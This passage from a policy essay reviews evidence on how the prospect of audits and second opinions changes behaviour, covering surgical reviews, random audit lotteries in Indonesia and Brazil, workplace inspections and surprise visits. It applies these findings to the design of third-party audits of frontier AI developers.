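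Other states' claims vary so widely that they probably did not all measure the same thing. Missouri officials said their programme had cut the operations it covered by 60%, Michigan's said 35% and Washington's 12%, although the three programmes covered many of the same operations. A later evaluation in Colorado at least compared Medicaid patients with a demographically similar group outside Medicaid. It found lower rates of two operations among patients who were required to get a second opinion, but the groups could have differed in other ways.

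The government's own experiment with Medicare was voluntary. For about three years from 1978, patients in the New York and Detroit areas could get a second opinion from a panel of surgeons without paying their usual share of the cost. Only 2% of eligible patients in New York did so, and the scheme had a marginal effect on surgery. The evaluation found that 20% of patients advised to have surgery were already getting second opinions on their own. New York surgeons therefore already faced a one-in-five chance that a colleague would examine their advice, and the scheme added little to it. We can't infer from the experiment how surgeons would respond to a 2% audit rate if they had faced no review before.

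At a 1985 hearing, the chair, Senator John Heinz, asked Scott whether the government had any controlled experiment comparing compulsory second opinions with the peer review that officials preferred. Scott said that none was planned. Lindsey and Newhouse (1990) later reviewed the published research and found that every study lacked at least one of three things: a proper control group, a full account of costs and outcomes, or enough time and patients to measure a change in a general population. They called the value of the programmes an open question.

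The programmes were already losing support by then. Michigan ended its programme in 1990, partly because half the patients who received a negative second opinion had the operation anyway. Insurers told the HHS Office of Inspector General that the early savings were no longer possible because consultants now confirmed most recommendations. In 1983 the office had urged the government to make second opinions compulsory throughout Medicare and Medicaid, but it now called the evidence inconclusive and supported dropping a rule that would have required them in Medicaid.

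Michigan officials thought elective surgery had declined partly because doctors had grown used to having colleagues review their work. If so, the programme's success may have made it look ineffective. But the same figures would have appeared if surgeons had only learned to write more persuasive referrals, or if consultants had stopped disagreeing with them. To find out which explanation was right, the state would have had to stop reviewing some surgeons and see whether they operated more, but it moved them all to a different system of review.

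### A trial with a control group

The best evidence on the sentinel effect comes from childbirth. Althabe, Belizan and colleagues (2004), in *Mandatory second opinion to reduce rates of unnecessary caesarean sections*, paired 36 similar hospitals in Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Guatemala and Mexico. They randomly chose one hospital in each pair to require doctors who decided on a non-emergency caesarean to consult a colleague of equal or higher rank. The colleague applied written guidelines and discussed the case, but the first doctor made the final decision. The researchers compared the six months before the rule with the six months after it. Thirty-four hospitals finished the trial, with a total of 149,276 deliveries.

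The caesarean rate fell by 7.3% relative to the control hospitals, far short of the 25% the researchers had hoped for. *Hospitals with Second Opinion Policy Perform Fewer Cesarean Sections*, London's digest of the trial, reports that doctors obtained a second opinion for 88% of non-emergency caesareans. The consultant agreed 96% of the time, and the discussion changed the first doctor's decision in only 2% of cases. If those changes removed 2% of the caesareans, doctors must have proposed about 5% fewer before consulting anyone. Most of the reduction would then be a sentinel effect, even though the consultants had no power to stop a caesarean.

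That 5% is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the total reduction runs from 0.2% to 14.5%. At the low end, the changed decisions would more than explain the result, and there would be no sentinel effect. At the high end, doctors would have proposed about 13% fewer caesareans. The hospitals with the new rule also started with a higher rate of caesareans during labour than the control hospitals (17% of deliveries against 15%), so some of their decline could have been a return to normal.

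The change may also be due to the guidelines that came with the rule, since a doctor who reads good guidelines may do fewer caesareans even if no colleague ever asks about one. A third group of hospitals that received the guidelines without the compulsory consultation would have separated learning from the sentinel effect. The trial does rule out the other main explanations. Researchers collected the same data in the control hospitals, so neither being studied nor a trend that affected both groups can explain the difference.

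The table compares the three programmes that reported both a direct and a total effect. The last column shows the reduction in proposals that would be needed to produce the total effect. This reduction is calculated from the published figures, and none of the studies measured it.

| Programme | Compared with | Operations stopped by the review | Total fall in operations | Implied change in proposals |
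|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell and New York Hospital | The same plans earlier | 9–14% | 10–18% | From a 10% fall to a 5% rise |
| Massachusetts Medicaid | The same state earlier | 1.7% | 20–23.8% | 19–22% fall |
| Latin American hospitals | Similar hospitals without the rule | About 2% | 7.3% | About a 5% fall |

The randomised trial's estimate is about a quarter of the Massachusetts one. Doctors in different countries making different decisions may well respond differently, but causes other than the reviews could also explain much more of the Massachusetts figure than of the trial's. A starting guess for the effect of reviewing every case should therefore be closer to 5% than to 20%.

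Althabe and colleagues used a control group, which Lindsey and Newhouse had found missing from much of the earlier work. They also tracked deaths and intensive care, and found no sign that the rule harmed mothers or babies. But six months is too short to show whether the effect lasts, and London notes that hospitals would still have to weigh the benefits against the cost.

A control group reveals the sentinel effect only if its doctors don't expect review. In a trial published in 1995, Rosenberg and colleagues compared real utilisation review, in which an insurer checks whether care is necessary, with a sham version. The doctors in both groups expected review. In the example of the 1,000 operations, surgeons facing a sham review would also propose only 850, and 30 patients would drop out, leaving 820. Surgeons facing a real review would perform 780. The difference is the 40 operations that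 the consultants stopped, so the comparison measures the direct effect but misses the 150 operations that were never proposed. A trial like this could find no difference even if expecting a review had changed every doctor's behaviour.

Measuring the sentinel effect requires a group of doctors who know that nobody will review them. Assigning whole hospitals to each group, as the Latin American trial did, also helps, because a surgeon who faces review for only half of their patients may adopt the same cautious habits for all of them. A sham review can also lose its effect over time, because doctors who see every request approved will eventually stop worrying about the next one.

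Research on insurers' second-opinion services for spinal surgery has mostly returned to comparing one period with another. The scoping review *Second opinions for spinal surgery* describes two such services. After one began, surgery fell by 29%, from 2.7 to 1.9 operations per 1,000 members. Under the other, surgery rose by 9% between 2008 and 2013. Neither figure separates the effect of the second opinions themselves from changes surgeons made in anticipation of them, and without control groups it is impossible to know how much either service contributed.

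Insurers have also moved towards prior authorisation, in which their own reviewers approve or refuse payment before treatment. In 1990, 34 of the states without compulsory second opinions used some version of it for Medicaid. Unlike most second surgeons, these reviewers can make a binding decision, so a doctor has more to lose from proposing a doubtful operation. Prior authorisation also adds paperwork to every request, including sound ones. Requests could therefore fall because doctors are choosing more carefully or because they are tired of filling in forms, and an insurer that counts only its refusals will not detect either effect.

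### From surgeons to AI developers

A law could require every AI developer to get an outside evaluator's written opinion before each release, but leave the final decision to the developer. This would be close to the rule in the Latin American trial, and the audit rate would be 100%.

Reviewers may not need a veto, which is the most encouraging part of the medical evidence. The consultants in the trial couldn't forbid a caesarean, and nine of the 14 state programmes paid for operations that the second surgeon had advised against. According to deterrence theory, a review with no sanction shouldn't deter anyone. If doctors nevertheless proposed fewer operations, they may have disliked having to defend a weak case to a colleague, or thought harder because they had to explain themselves. Engineers and managers at an AI company might respond the same way to an evaluator who reads their work.

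Developers can have far more money at stake than surgeons, however. A surgeon who drops a doubtful operation gives up one fee and may have other patients waiting. The developer in the launch example would give up $200 million by waiting three weeks for its hacking test. Mild embarrassment may tip a close decision, but it won't outweigh a sum like that. The surgical studies are therefore poor evidence that an advisory opinion would delay a major launch.

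Second-opinion programmes are better evidence about the many smaller choices that come before a release than about the release decision itself. In the weeks before a launch, an engineer may have to decide whether to repeat a test after a late change to the model or record a run that went badly. Either might take a day's work. Much elective surgery is similarly discretionary, which is why its rates vary by region. The Senate committee's staff reported that surgeons in the South performed hysterectomies 80% more often than those in the Northeast. If outside review of AI releases has a sentinel effect, it will probably appear first in the quality of tests and records, and only later, if at all, in launch dates.

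Even this may depend on repetition. Each hospital in the trial handled more than 1,000 deliveries a year, about a quarter of them caesareans, so its doctors went through the consultation often enough to learn what their colleagues would question. A developer with a few major releases a year would learn slowly. Its staff would also have months to prepare for each review, which makes a release more like a planned caesarean than one decided on during labour. The reduction in the trial came from caesareans decided on during labour. Planned ones rose by 2% relative to the control hospitals, a small increase that may be chance, but there is no sign that review reduced them.

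Publicity could give reviews more influence over AI releases than over surgery. A second opinion is usually private, and McCarthy said that at least half of patients in compulsory programmes asked the organisers not to tell their own doctor about it. An evaluator's opinion on a new model could be public, and a developer that released the model against that advice would have to explain the decision to customers, journalists and perhaps a court. The surgeons didn't face that pressure, but a developer might respond to it by hiring evaluators who seldom object.

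Second-opinion programmes also had to deal with reviewers who weren't independent. In 11 of the 14 states, the rules restricted business ties between the two surgeons. Larry Penberthy, a patient who testified at the Senate hearing, said that one of his second opinions had come from a working partner of the first doctor. Partners, he said, tend to share a philosophy and an interest in the same recommendation. AI evaluators who depend on a developer for access and future contracts are in a similar position, and a developer that expects a friendly opinion from them has no reason to prepare for criticism.

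Agreement on standards is weak in both surgery and AI auditing. The Senate committee's staff complained in 1985 that doctors did not agree on when an operation was justified. In the spinal studies, first and second surgeons agreed on whether a patient needed surgery between 0% and 83% of the time. Surgeons may respond to review even without settled standards, so the lack of them in AI audits doesn't rule out a sentinel effect, but it makes the direction of the effect harder to predict. A developer that can't tell what an evaluator will object to may test more widely, or it may treat the opinion as arbitrary and ignore it. Consultants in the Latin American trial received written guidelines, which is another reason for a rule on AI to name the required tests.

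Compulsory second-opinion programmes aimed to cover every patient with a listed operation, and although some cases slipped through, a surgeon could expect review nearly every time. If audits were random and covered 25% of cases, a developer could expect to avoid one three times out of four. The effect would probably be smaller than under full review, but the surgical studies don't show by how much. The share of elective surgery that Medicare's peer review organisations checked in advance ranged from about 14% to 100%. Comparing surgery rates across them could have shown how the response changes with the audit rate, provided that the organisations were otherwise similar.

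Voluntary review would be a poor substitute for compulsory review. When car workers in Michigan could choose whether to get a second opinion, consultants failed to confirm 30% of the recommended operations, about twice the rate in McCarthy's compulsory programmes, probably because patients sought another view when they already had doubts. If AI developers chose which releases to submit, they would have an incentive to do the opposite, sending evaluators the releases they were most confident about and holding back the doubtful ones.

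Even when review is compulsory, people can avoid it by reclassifying a decision. The trial exempted emergency caesareans, and Massachusetts listed only eight operations, so a doctor who wanted to avoid the second opinion could try to describe a case as an emergency or an unlisted operation. AI developers have more classifications to choose from. A company could keep a new model for internal use or call it a minor update. If the law lets developers classify their own models, a fall in the number of risky releases submitted for review might mean only that they have learned to classify them as exempt.

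## Random selection: what field studies show about organisations at risk of audit

Several governments choose whom to audit by lottery, and researchers have used those lotteries to measure the effect of audits on village road projects, town halls and workplaces. These studies can show how organisations behave when an audit is only a possibility, which second-opinion programmes can't.

### Lotteries and target lists

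A regulator with money for 25 audits can choose releases at random or pick the ones that look most dangerous. Targeting usually finds more violations. Suppose 10% of all releases involve a violation, but the rate is 30% among those flagged by tips and past records. If an audit catches 70% of violations, 25 random audits would find about two and 25 targeted audits about five. At $2 million per audit, the random programme would spend about $45 million checking releases with no violation, and the targeted one about $35 million.

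A lottery costs more than targeting, but it puts every developer at risk of an audit. A developer that knows it isn't on the target list has little reason to fear an audit, and one that is on the list may get off it by looking safer than it is. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety in the United States, has had this problem. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, targeting by injury rate sends OSHA inspectors to many firms that fully comply with the rules, and misses firms that report injuries inaccurately or whose hazards have not yet hurt anyone. If a regulator targeted AI developers by the number of incidents they reported, developers could avoid audits by reporting fewer.

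Random selection also lets auditors estimate how common violations are. If they draw 25 releases at random and find violations in five, the best estimate of the industry-wide violation rate is 20%, or 29% after allowing for violations they missed. The estimate is rough, since the 95% confidence interval for a sample this small is about 7% to 41%, even before that correction. But auditors could infer almost nothing about unaudited releases from finding five violations in 25 targeted audits.

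In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) studied an OSHA programme that allocated some inspections at random. Using machine learning, they estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where visits would help most. In The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, they put the gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over a decade. The estimate covers only injuries prevented at the workplaces visited, not those prevented because other workplaces take more care for fear of a visit. The researchers had records from tens of thousands of workplaces, whereas frontier developers make too few releases to train such a system.

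Regulators can combine random selection with targeting by risk. OSHA's programme first listed workplaces with high injury rates and then, in many cases, randomly chose which of them to inspect. An AI regulator could give every release some chance of an audit and riskier releases a higher one. If it recorded each release's chance of selection, it could still estimate the overall violation rate by giving more weight to findings from releases that were less likely to be selected.

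### Villages and towns that expected an audit

The clearest test of an audit threat comes from 608 Indonesian villages, each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its government normally spent in a year, and had about a 4% chance of a government audit. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) randomly selected 283 of the villages to be told that they would certainly be audited. They were told after they had won the money but before they started building. All the study villages in a subdistrict got the same treatment, because an audit in one village might have frightened nearby officials who were not expecting one.

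Olken measured the missing money without relying on the auditors. Engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much material the builders had used, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. He compared the estimated cost with what each village claimed to have spent. He also built four short test roads to measure how much material is lost when none is stolen.

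About 28% of the road spending was missing in villages without a promised audit, compared with 19% in villages with one. Across his analyses, Olken estimated a reduction of about 8 percentage points, or 30% of the original level, although one version gave only 4.8 points, which could have been due to chance. The final audits took place after the engineers had finished measuring. Auditors had visited one village per subdistrict during construction to show that the threat was real, but the effect was no different there. The villages therefore seem to have changed their behaviour because they expected an audit, rather than because auditors corrected anything.

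Almost a fifth of the money was unaccounted for even in villages that were certain to be audited. The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but most were procedural faults, such as missing receipts, which rarely prove theft. Prosecutions were also rare, and the main sanction was the shame of having the auditors read out their findings at a public meeting. The audits had most effect where the village head faced re-election within two years, and missing spending there fell to an estimated 6%. Officials' relatives got more of the jobs on audited projects, so some of the misconduct may have shifted to hiring, which the auditors did not check.

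An experiment in Brazil tested an audit rate of 25%, which falls between the two rates in Olken's villages, 4% and 100%. Since 2003, Brazil's federal audit agency has chosen municipalities to audit with the same machinery as a national money lottery. For the experiment, described in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, Litschig and Zamboni (2011) worked with the agency to raise the odds for 120 municipalities. In May 2009, the agency drew the 120 by lot and wrote to their mayors that it would audit 30 of these municipalities a year later. Their audit rate was therefore 25% for that year, compared with about 5% elsewhere.

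The share of audited funds involved in corrupt procurement (the buying of goods and services) fell by about 10 percentage points, from roughly 18%. The share of purchases with evidence of corruption fell by about 15 points, from 32%. Both estimates are imprecise because the agency audited only 30 of the high-risk towns. In a comparison with towns audited in the same month, the reduction in the share of funds could be anywhere from almost zero to 19 points.

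The same letter had no detectable effect on health services in the same towns. In both groups, about half of households reported that community health workers visited less often than the required once a month. Litschig and Zamboni suggest that the sanctions explain the difference. Procurement officials must document every step of a purchase and can go to prison for fraud. A health worker who skips visits risks at most losing the job, and can dispute a patient's complaint. In a third area, cash benefits for poor families, they found little fraud even without the extra threat, so there was not much to deter.

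An AI developer that skips a test named in its safety framework is in a similar position to the procurement officials, because an auditor can check whether the results are on file. A vague promise of "appropriate testing" is more like the clinic's opening hours, and raising the audit rate from 5% to 25% would do little to enforce it.

The Brazilian results measure corruption by what the auditors found, so some of the decline could be better concealment, a problem Olken's study avoided. Litschig and Zamboni looked separately at irregularities that are hard to hide, such as using a purchasing method that the law doesn't allow for so large a sum, and those fell too. But they couldn't rule out that officials stole from funds outside the agency's remit instead, or waited until the year was over.

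Audits can also discourage useful activity. Ramos (2018), in *Estimating the nature of political corruption*, found that Brazilian mayors who faced a higher chance of audit asked for less money for infrastructure. Litschig and Zamboni found no change in federal funding to towns at high risk of audit, so the loss may have been small or confined to certain projects. A developer might similarly cancel a useful minor release to avoid the trouble of an audit.

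The experiment was still good value on Litschig and Zamboni's rough figures. The higher audit rate required 24 more audits at about $50,000 each, or $1.2 million. If only a tenth of the money involved in corruption was wasted or stolen, the 120 towns saved about $6 million.

### After the auditors leave

These two experiments measured the effect of the threat of an audit, which differs from the effect of having been audited. An audited organisation has corrected some faults and learned what auditors look for, and it may now expect another visit or think it is safe for a while. Comparing organisations that were and were not selected in an audit lottery shows only the effect of having been audited because, as in the trial of sham reviews, both groups faced the same threat beforehand.

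*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) applied this comparison to the Brazilian lottery, which had audited 1,949 municipalities by 2015, some more than once. Among towns audited in later rounds, corruption was 8% lower in those that had been audited before than in those on their first audit, although both groups had faced the same chance of selection. This proportional fall is much smaller than the drop of more than half in corrupt procurement spending that Litschig and Zamboni estimated for a greater threat of audit.

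Avis and colleagues think that being audited made the risk of another audit seem more real to mayors, who could work out the odds in any one lottery but did not know how many lotteries would follow. News of other towns' audits had a similar effect. In places with local media, each additional audit of a neighbouring town reduced corruption by 7.5%. A past audit also raised the likelihood of legal action by 20%, and in their model most of the improvement comes from fear of legal consequences. They found no reduction in mere mismanagement, which is discouraging for AI audits if many violations turn out to be mistakes.

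Inspections also seem to make workplaces safer. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 Californian workplaces chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. There was no detectable harm to the inspected workplaces' sales, employment or survival.

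*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* is less like an experiment than its title suggests. According to a US Department of Labor review, the researchers did not know which firms had been entered in the random draw, so they had to build their own comparison group. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip a firm that had been selected. The review rates the evidence as moderate.

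A later study by the same researchers did use a full lottery, covering 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates between 2001 and 2010. According to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. For workplaces that inspectors actually visited, the reduction was 4%. That may be too low, because inspectors later visited 24% of the workplaces that were not chosen, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups. A different analysis in Johnson and colleagues' 2023 paper gave an effect of 9%.

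Tax records give reason to worry that large companies may react differently from small workplaces. *Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2015) found that American corporations gradually became more aggressive in reducing their taxes for a few years after an audit, then sharply less aggressive. An earlier presentation of the research, *The Impact of Legal Enforcement* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2013), used about 8 million company tax records from 1996 to 2009. It measured aggressiveness mainly by how little tax a firm paid relative to its earnings, which covers lawful avoidance as well as cheating.

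The companies may have believed that the tax authority would not return soon. Researchers call this the bomb-crater effect, after the idea that a shell rarely lands in the same hole twice. Audited firms in the data went about 3.9 years between audits, so it would make sense to relax compliance for a few years and then tighten it. Some firms may instead have learned that the penalties were milder than they had feared. Those that had to pay extra tax after an audit became more aggressive about tax. The tax authority did not choose these companies at random, and it audited large ones more often, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from random audits would be.

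Individual taxpayers responded better on average. *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2018) used random audits from 2006 to 2009 and found that people paid substantially more tax in the years after an audit. The effect faded quickly where no third party, such as an employer, reported their income to the authorities, and it was smaller for sophisticated taxpayers. Both limits may apply to frontier developers, because they are sophisticated and outsiders hold few independent records of what they test.

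The table separates the studies of a threat from those of a past audit.

| Study | Who faced audits | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olken | Indonesian villages | A certain audit with a 4% chance | Missing spending about 8 points lower |
| Litschig and Zamboni | Brazilian municipalities | A 25% chance with about 5% | Share of funds in corrupt procurement about 10 points lower; no change in health services |
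| Avis and colleagues | Brazilian municipalities | Towns with and without a past audit | Corruption 8% lower after an audit |
| Levine and colleagues | Californian workplaces | Inspected workplaces with similar uninspected ones | Injury rate 9.4% lower |
| Arnold Ventures | High-injury American workplaces | Winners and losers of an inspection lottery | Serious injuries 3% lower, possibly by chance |
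| DeBacker and colleagues | American corporations | The same firms before and after an audit | More aggressive for a few years, then a sharp reversal |

Whether an AI developer would relax after an audit depends partly on how the regulator selects companies. If the regulator audited them in rotation, a developer audited in March would be safe until all its rivals had been audited, and relaxing would be rational. A separate draw for each release would avoid this, but the developer might still misjudge its chances. In the launch example, a 25% audit rate and a $1.2 billion fine just outweigh the $200 million gain from skipping the hacking test. If an audit last month leads the developer to put the chance of another at 10%, it will expect to lose only $84 million and will skip the test. The regulator could counter this by re-auditing some companies soon after their first audit, so that everyone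 can see it happens.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Random selection does little to deter violations if the auditor hides most of what it finds. If an auditor that wants to keep a client reports only a fifth of the violations it discovers, the effective detection rate falls from 70% to 14%. With a $1.2 billion penalty, the expected fine is then at most $168 million, even if an audit is certain, which is less than a $200 million gain from the violation.

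The audits studied in Indonesia and Brazil worked partly because the auditors were fairly honest. Olken compared the auditors' findings with those of his engineers and found that villages whose paperwork the auditors scored higher also had less money missing. In Brazil, the federal government pays auditors well and gives them no bonus for finding faults. They work in teams of about ten, which makes it expensive to bribe them all, and another agency inspects their work. They visit each town only once, at a time local officials can't predict, so the auditors and officials can't build a relationship.

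Private auditors who depend on their clients have weaker protection against pressure from them. In an experiment published in 2013, Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central pool and had some of their readings checked again. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

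Most current plans for auditing AI developers are closer to the arrangement that the Gujarat experiment replaced. Under the Illinois law, developers will choose and pay their auditors. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives since July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed private verifiers. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five approved verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court.

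Supporters of private verification, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the policy writer Dean Ball, argue that agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies building it, and that fixed rules can't keep up with the technology. They say private verifiers are closer to the work and that competition should improve their standards. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that a verifier chosen and paid by the developer has a financial reason to be lenient. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money.

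Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, prefer a shared fund that would select and pay the assessors. AI companies would contribute perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate that a large company would contribute $10 million to $50 million. That would pay for at most 10 to 50 audits at AAL-2, the second assurance level, which cost at least $1 million each. They cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. They also doubt that insurance alone could easily serve the same purpose, since harm from AI could be global and affect many policyholders at once.

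A state could use private expertise without letting developers pick their own auditors. It could license several competing firms and assign them by lot, as in Gujarat, with the developer paying a fixed fee into a fund. Because few people in the field are qualified, random assignment may send a team that specialises in biological risks to examine a test of computer hacking. Separate draws for each specialism would solve most of this. The shared fund would also need protection from its contributors, who might all prefer lenient auditors even though none of them can choose one. Rechecking a random sample of finished audits would help.

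### How closely these organisations resemble an AI developer

The organisations in these studies have little in common with a frontier developer that earns more than $500 million a year. A village committee had $8,800 to spend on a road, most of the Brazilian municipalities had fewer than 20,000 inhabitants, and the Californian study covered firms with a single site. None of them could match a frontier developer's lawyers and engineers, or the extent to which it understands its product better than an auditor does.

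The corporations in the tax research are the closest match to AI developers in expertise and stakes. They employ specialists, deal with auditors repeatedly and can gain large sums by testing the limits of the rules. But most were far smaller than a frontier developer, since public companies and multinationals were very rare in the data. The corporations were also the group that behaved worse for a few years after an audit, so a regulator should not assume that auditing an AI developer once will make its next release safer.

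Brazilian procurement is the best guide to how the threat of an audit affects behaviour, because officials left records that auditors could check and faced a realistic audit rate. But the sanctions in Brazil were much more personal. A mayor convicted of corruption can go to prison for one to eight years, and a procurement official can be fired and imprisoned. Under American AI laws, the company faces a fine of at most a few million dollars per violation. With sanctions that small, a 25% audit rate may affect AI releases about as much as it affected Brazil's health workers.

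## Lack of notice: what surprise adds to random selection

A lottery can decide which releases an auditor examines, but the regulator must still decide when to tell the developer. If the developer learns of the audit before launch, it can test the chosen release properly and the others less thoroughly. If it learns after launch but well before the auditor arrives, it can repair or hide any problems.

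### Whether, when and what

A developer may not know whether an audit will happen, when it will happen or what the auditor will examine. If a law requires one audit a year on a random day, the developer doesn't know the date but knows that an auditor will come. If auditors always examine the best-known product, it also knows which files to keep in order. When a regulator picks a release at random and gives a month's notice, the developer can't predict the choice but has time to prepare.

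Uncertainty about whether an audit will happen matters most when a developer is deciding whether to release. In the launch example, skipping the hacking test gains the developer $200 million, the fine is $1.2 billion and the detection rate is 70%. If the regulator draws 25 of every 100 releases before launch and tells the developers, those 25 expect to lose $840 million if they skip the test, so they comply, while the other 75 have no reason to. If the regulator makes the same draw after launch, all 100 face an expected loss of $210 million and comply, which prevents 75 violations with the same number of audits.

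Notice after launch weakens deterrence by lowering the detection rate. If h is the share of otherwise detectable violations that the developer can hide or repair in time, the violation does not pay when

p × d × (1 − h) × F ≥ B.

At a 25% audit rate, deterrence in the example fails once notice lets developers hide more than about 5% of violations. If they can hide a third, the regulator needs an audit rate of about 36% instead of 24%. The 12 extra audits per 100 releases would cost $24 million at $2 million each. The calculation leaves out the risk developers take by covering up violations, since one caught forging records would probably face a heavier sanction than one caught skipping a test.

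### What people do with notice

Many American air-quality monitors have run only one day in six, on a calendar that the government publishes in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite measurements to show that particle pollution was about 1.6% higher on days when the monitors were off. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days. The average gap is small, perhaps because most sources of pollution can't easily change their output from day to day. AI developers can more easily change some of their daily practices, such as how closely they monitor the AI agents working inside the company.

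Restaurants can also respond quickly. The economist Matthew Makofske found fewer violations at hygiene inspections that restaurants could anticipate. A cook who expects an inspector can throw out old food and wipe the counters, so the inspector learns little about conditions on an ordinary day.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates American auditors, inspects some of each large firm's finished audits every year and keeps its selection confidential. Staff at KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, obtained the lists before the inspections through people who worked or had worked at the regulator. They rechecked the listed audits, improved the paperwork and in some cases did work that the original team had missed. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating in staff training exams.

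KPMG is more like a frontier developer than a restaurant is, because it is rich, expert and used to dealing with its regulator. Leaks are a serious risk in AI too, because some people move between evaluators and developers. A regulator could reduce this risk by randomly selecting each release for audit only when the audit team is ready to start, so that there is no list of upcoming audits to steal.

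*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compares patient deaths during and around surprise inspections at 1,984 hospitals. The hospitals knew roughly how often inspectors would come but not in which week. Among patients admitted in the week of an inspection, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the three weeks before or after. The adjusted difference was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), and it was larger at major teaching hospitals.

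The comparison includes the weeks after the visit, so the improvement can't have lasted in full. Hospital staff probably paid closer attention while the surveyors were there, then returned to their usual habits. The study can't show how much the threat of a survey helped in ordinary weeks, since every hospital faced that threat throughout. But if the threat had already made staff as careful as they could be, the surveyors' arrival would have changed nothing. An AI auditor may likewise see better conduct on the day of a surprise visit than on the day before, so it should give more weight to records made before anyone knew about the visit.

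### A simulated company that knows the schedule

In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) isolate the value of keeping audit dates secret. They simulate a company that reports a score in each of 12 rounds and an auditor who checks four rounds chosen at random. When the company knew the dates, it reported honestly in those four rounds and overstated the score by 5 percentage points in the other eight, and the auditor never caught it in 30 runs.

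The researchers then kept the dates private and tried two simple strategies. The company either overstated its score in every round or guessed which four rounds the auditor would check and was honest only in those. The auditor caught both strategies in all 30 runs, usually within the first few rounds. To escape by guessing, the company would have to get all four dates right, a 1 in 495 chance.

Stricter follow-up did not compensate for published dates. Burnat and Davidson also tested an auditor who checked two rounds the company knew about in advance and promised to check every later round if either showed a suspicious gap. The company was honest in those two rounds, so the auditor never found a reason to look further.

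Keeping audit dates secret can't make up for too few test cases either. For a score near 50%, the auditor allows about 3 points for chance error when the company reports on 1,000 cases, but about 10 points when it reports on 100. A company that cut its sample to 100 could therefore overstate its score by 5 points and pass even if the auditor checked every round. A rule that flagged any report based on fewer than 500 cases caught the company at the first audit. A standard for AI releases would similarly need to set a minimum number of test cases.

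The simulation has no fines, and the company never changes its strategy after getting caught, so the results show how secrecy affects detection but not whether secrecy deters anyone. Burnat and Davidson also chose the simulation's numbers to bring out these mechanisms rather than taking them from the behaviour of real companies.

### What a developer could change in an AI release

The harm from advance notice depends on what the auditor wants to examine. The table gives rough estimates of what a developer with full control of its own records could do to each part of a release file, from honest repairs to forgery.

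| Item | Within a day | Within a week | Within a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation records | Delete a bad run or backdate a report | Repeat short tests and keep the best result | Do much of a missing test, or substitute a shorter one |
| Safety-case drafts | Reword a conclusion or delete a critical comment | Rewrite the argument to fit the results | Commission new supporting analysis |
| Approval minutes | Alter the minutes or write them late | Agree on a shared account of the meeting | Have the board approve the release retrospectively |
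| Access logs | Delete entries | Remove excessive permissions | Let old entries expire under routine deletion rules |
| Deployed safeguards | Tighten a filter or extend monitoring | Adjust and retest a filter | Build and install a new safeguard |
| The model itself | Switch to another existing version | Train it further to refuse likely test questions | Replace it with a more thoroughly retrained version |

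A month is too short to complete the seven-week hacking test in the launch example, but long enough for a developer to run a four-week version and claim that was always the plan. To prevent this, the developer could register its list of tests before starting them and have its computers automatically save the raw results with the time of each run. At launch, it would send an outside body a cryptographic fingerprint of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The code doesn't reveal the files' contents, so the developer wouldn't have to share trade secrets. Even a shallow audit could then expose a backdated report, though it could still miss a test run outside the logging system.

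A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough to release. Its drafts show which doubts its writers raised and which they dropped. Document software usually keeps earlier versions, and a digital fingerprint of the full history at launch would stop anyone from later deleting parts of it undetected. The company should also lock the exact version that managers read before approving the release, because a later version may be better but can't show what they knew at the time.

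**Approval minutes.** Minutes are easy to rewrite because they are short and few people know what happened at the meeting. The developer could program its release system to block a model's launch until named managers have signed a time-stamped approval listing any unfinished tests. This would record the decision but not the discussion behind it. To learn about the discussion, the auditor would have to interview the participants separately, preferably on the first day, because they can agree on a story within hours.

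**Access logs** record which employees and AI agents used a system, and when. A company that deletes logs after 30 days to save space can lose them before an audit without any dishonesty. An auditor who may arrive half a year after launch needs a rule that the company keep logs for longer than that, with a copy that its own administrators can't edit.

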